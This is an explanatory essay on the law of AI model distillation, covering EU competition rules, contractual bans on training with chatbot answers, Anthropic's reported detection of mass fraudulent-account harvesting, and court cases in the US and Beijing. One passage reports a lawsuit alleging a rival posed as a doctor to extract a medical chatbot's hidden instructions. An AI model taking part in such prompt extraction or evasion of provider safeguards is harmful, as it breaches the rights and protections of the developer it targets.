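European law might be stricter. EU rules on technology licences have long denied automatic approval to terms that restrict a licensee's own research, unless the restriction is needed to protect secret know-how. A ban imposed by a dominant developer could also be an abuse of its position. However, the EU's Data Act forbids people who obtain data from a connected device from using it to build a competing device, so European lawmakers accept the basic idea. A narrow ban on cloning a model would be easier to defend than one covering any product that might compete.

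If the leading developers all keep their bans, start-ups would have only the open models to learn from, even if each developer has good reasons for its own ban. An agreement among the developers to keep the bans would be a much clearer violation of competition law than the bans themselves.

Contractual bans on using a chatbot's answers to train competing models are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It responded mainly by improving its detection and asking governments and other companies for help. A contract claim would have required it to find the account holders, link them to a developer and enforce a judgment in China. The terms also bind only people who accepted them. In 2023 researchers trained the chatbot Vicuna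 on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and a developer that collects answers this way may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

No court is known to have ruled for a leading developer in a distillation case, but smaller disputes suggest what a claim might look like. In 2025 the medical chatbot company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, accusing it of posing as a doctor to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions. OpenEvidence relied partly on its terms of use and on trade-secret law. The same year, a Beijing court held that a camera-app company had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of a model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had built to turn photos into comics. The camera-app company had copied the model itself, whereas a distiller copies only a model's behaviour and so has more room to argue that it did independent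 work.

Older laws on copied information would give AI developers uneven protection against distillers, who train their models on another model's answers. American misappropriation law fits poorly because a model's answers are neither urgent news nor facts that the developer gathered. American developers can't claim the European database right. Under Japan's rules on shared data, a company would struggle to show that answers written on demand are data it has accumulated. Korea's catch-all clause on unfair competition looks most useful, because a distiller often competes directly with the developer whose investment it exploits.

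Arguments that developers make in other cases can also be used against them. Anthropic says that Reddit's claims, including breach of its terms of use, are in substance copyright claims. If a court agreed, a distiller could say the same about Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would reply that its customers open an account and expressly accept its conditions, while a crawler only visits a public page. That distinction may well persuade a judge, and it would also help any website that put its pages behind a login.
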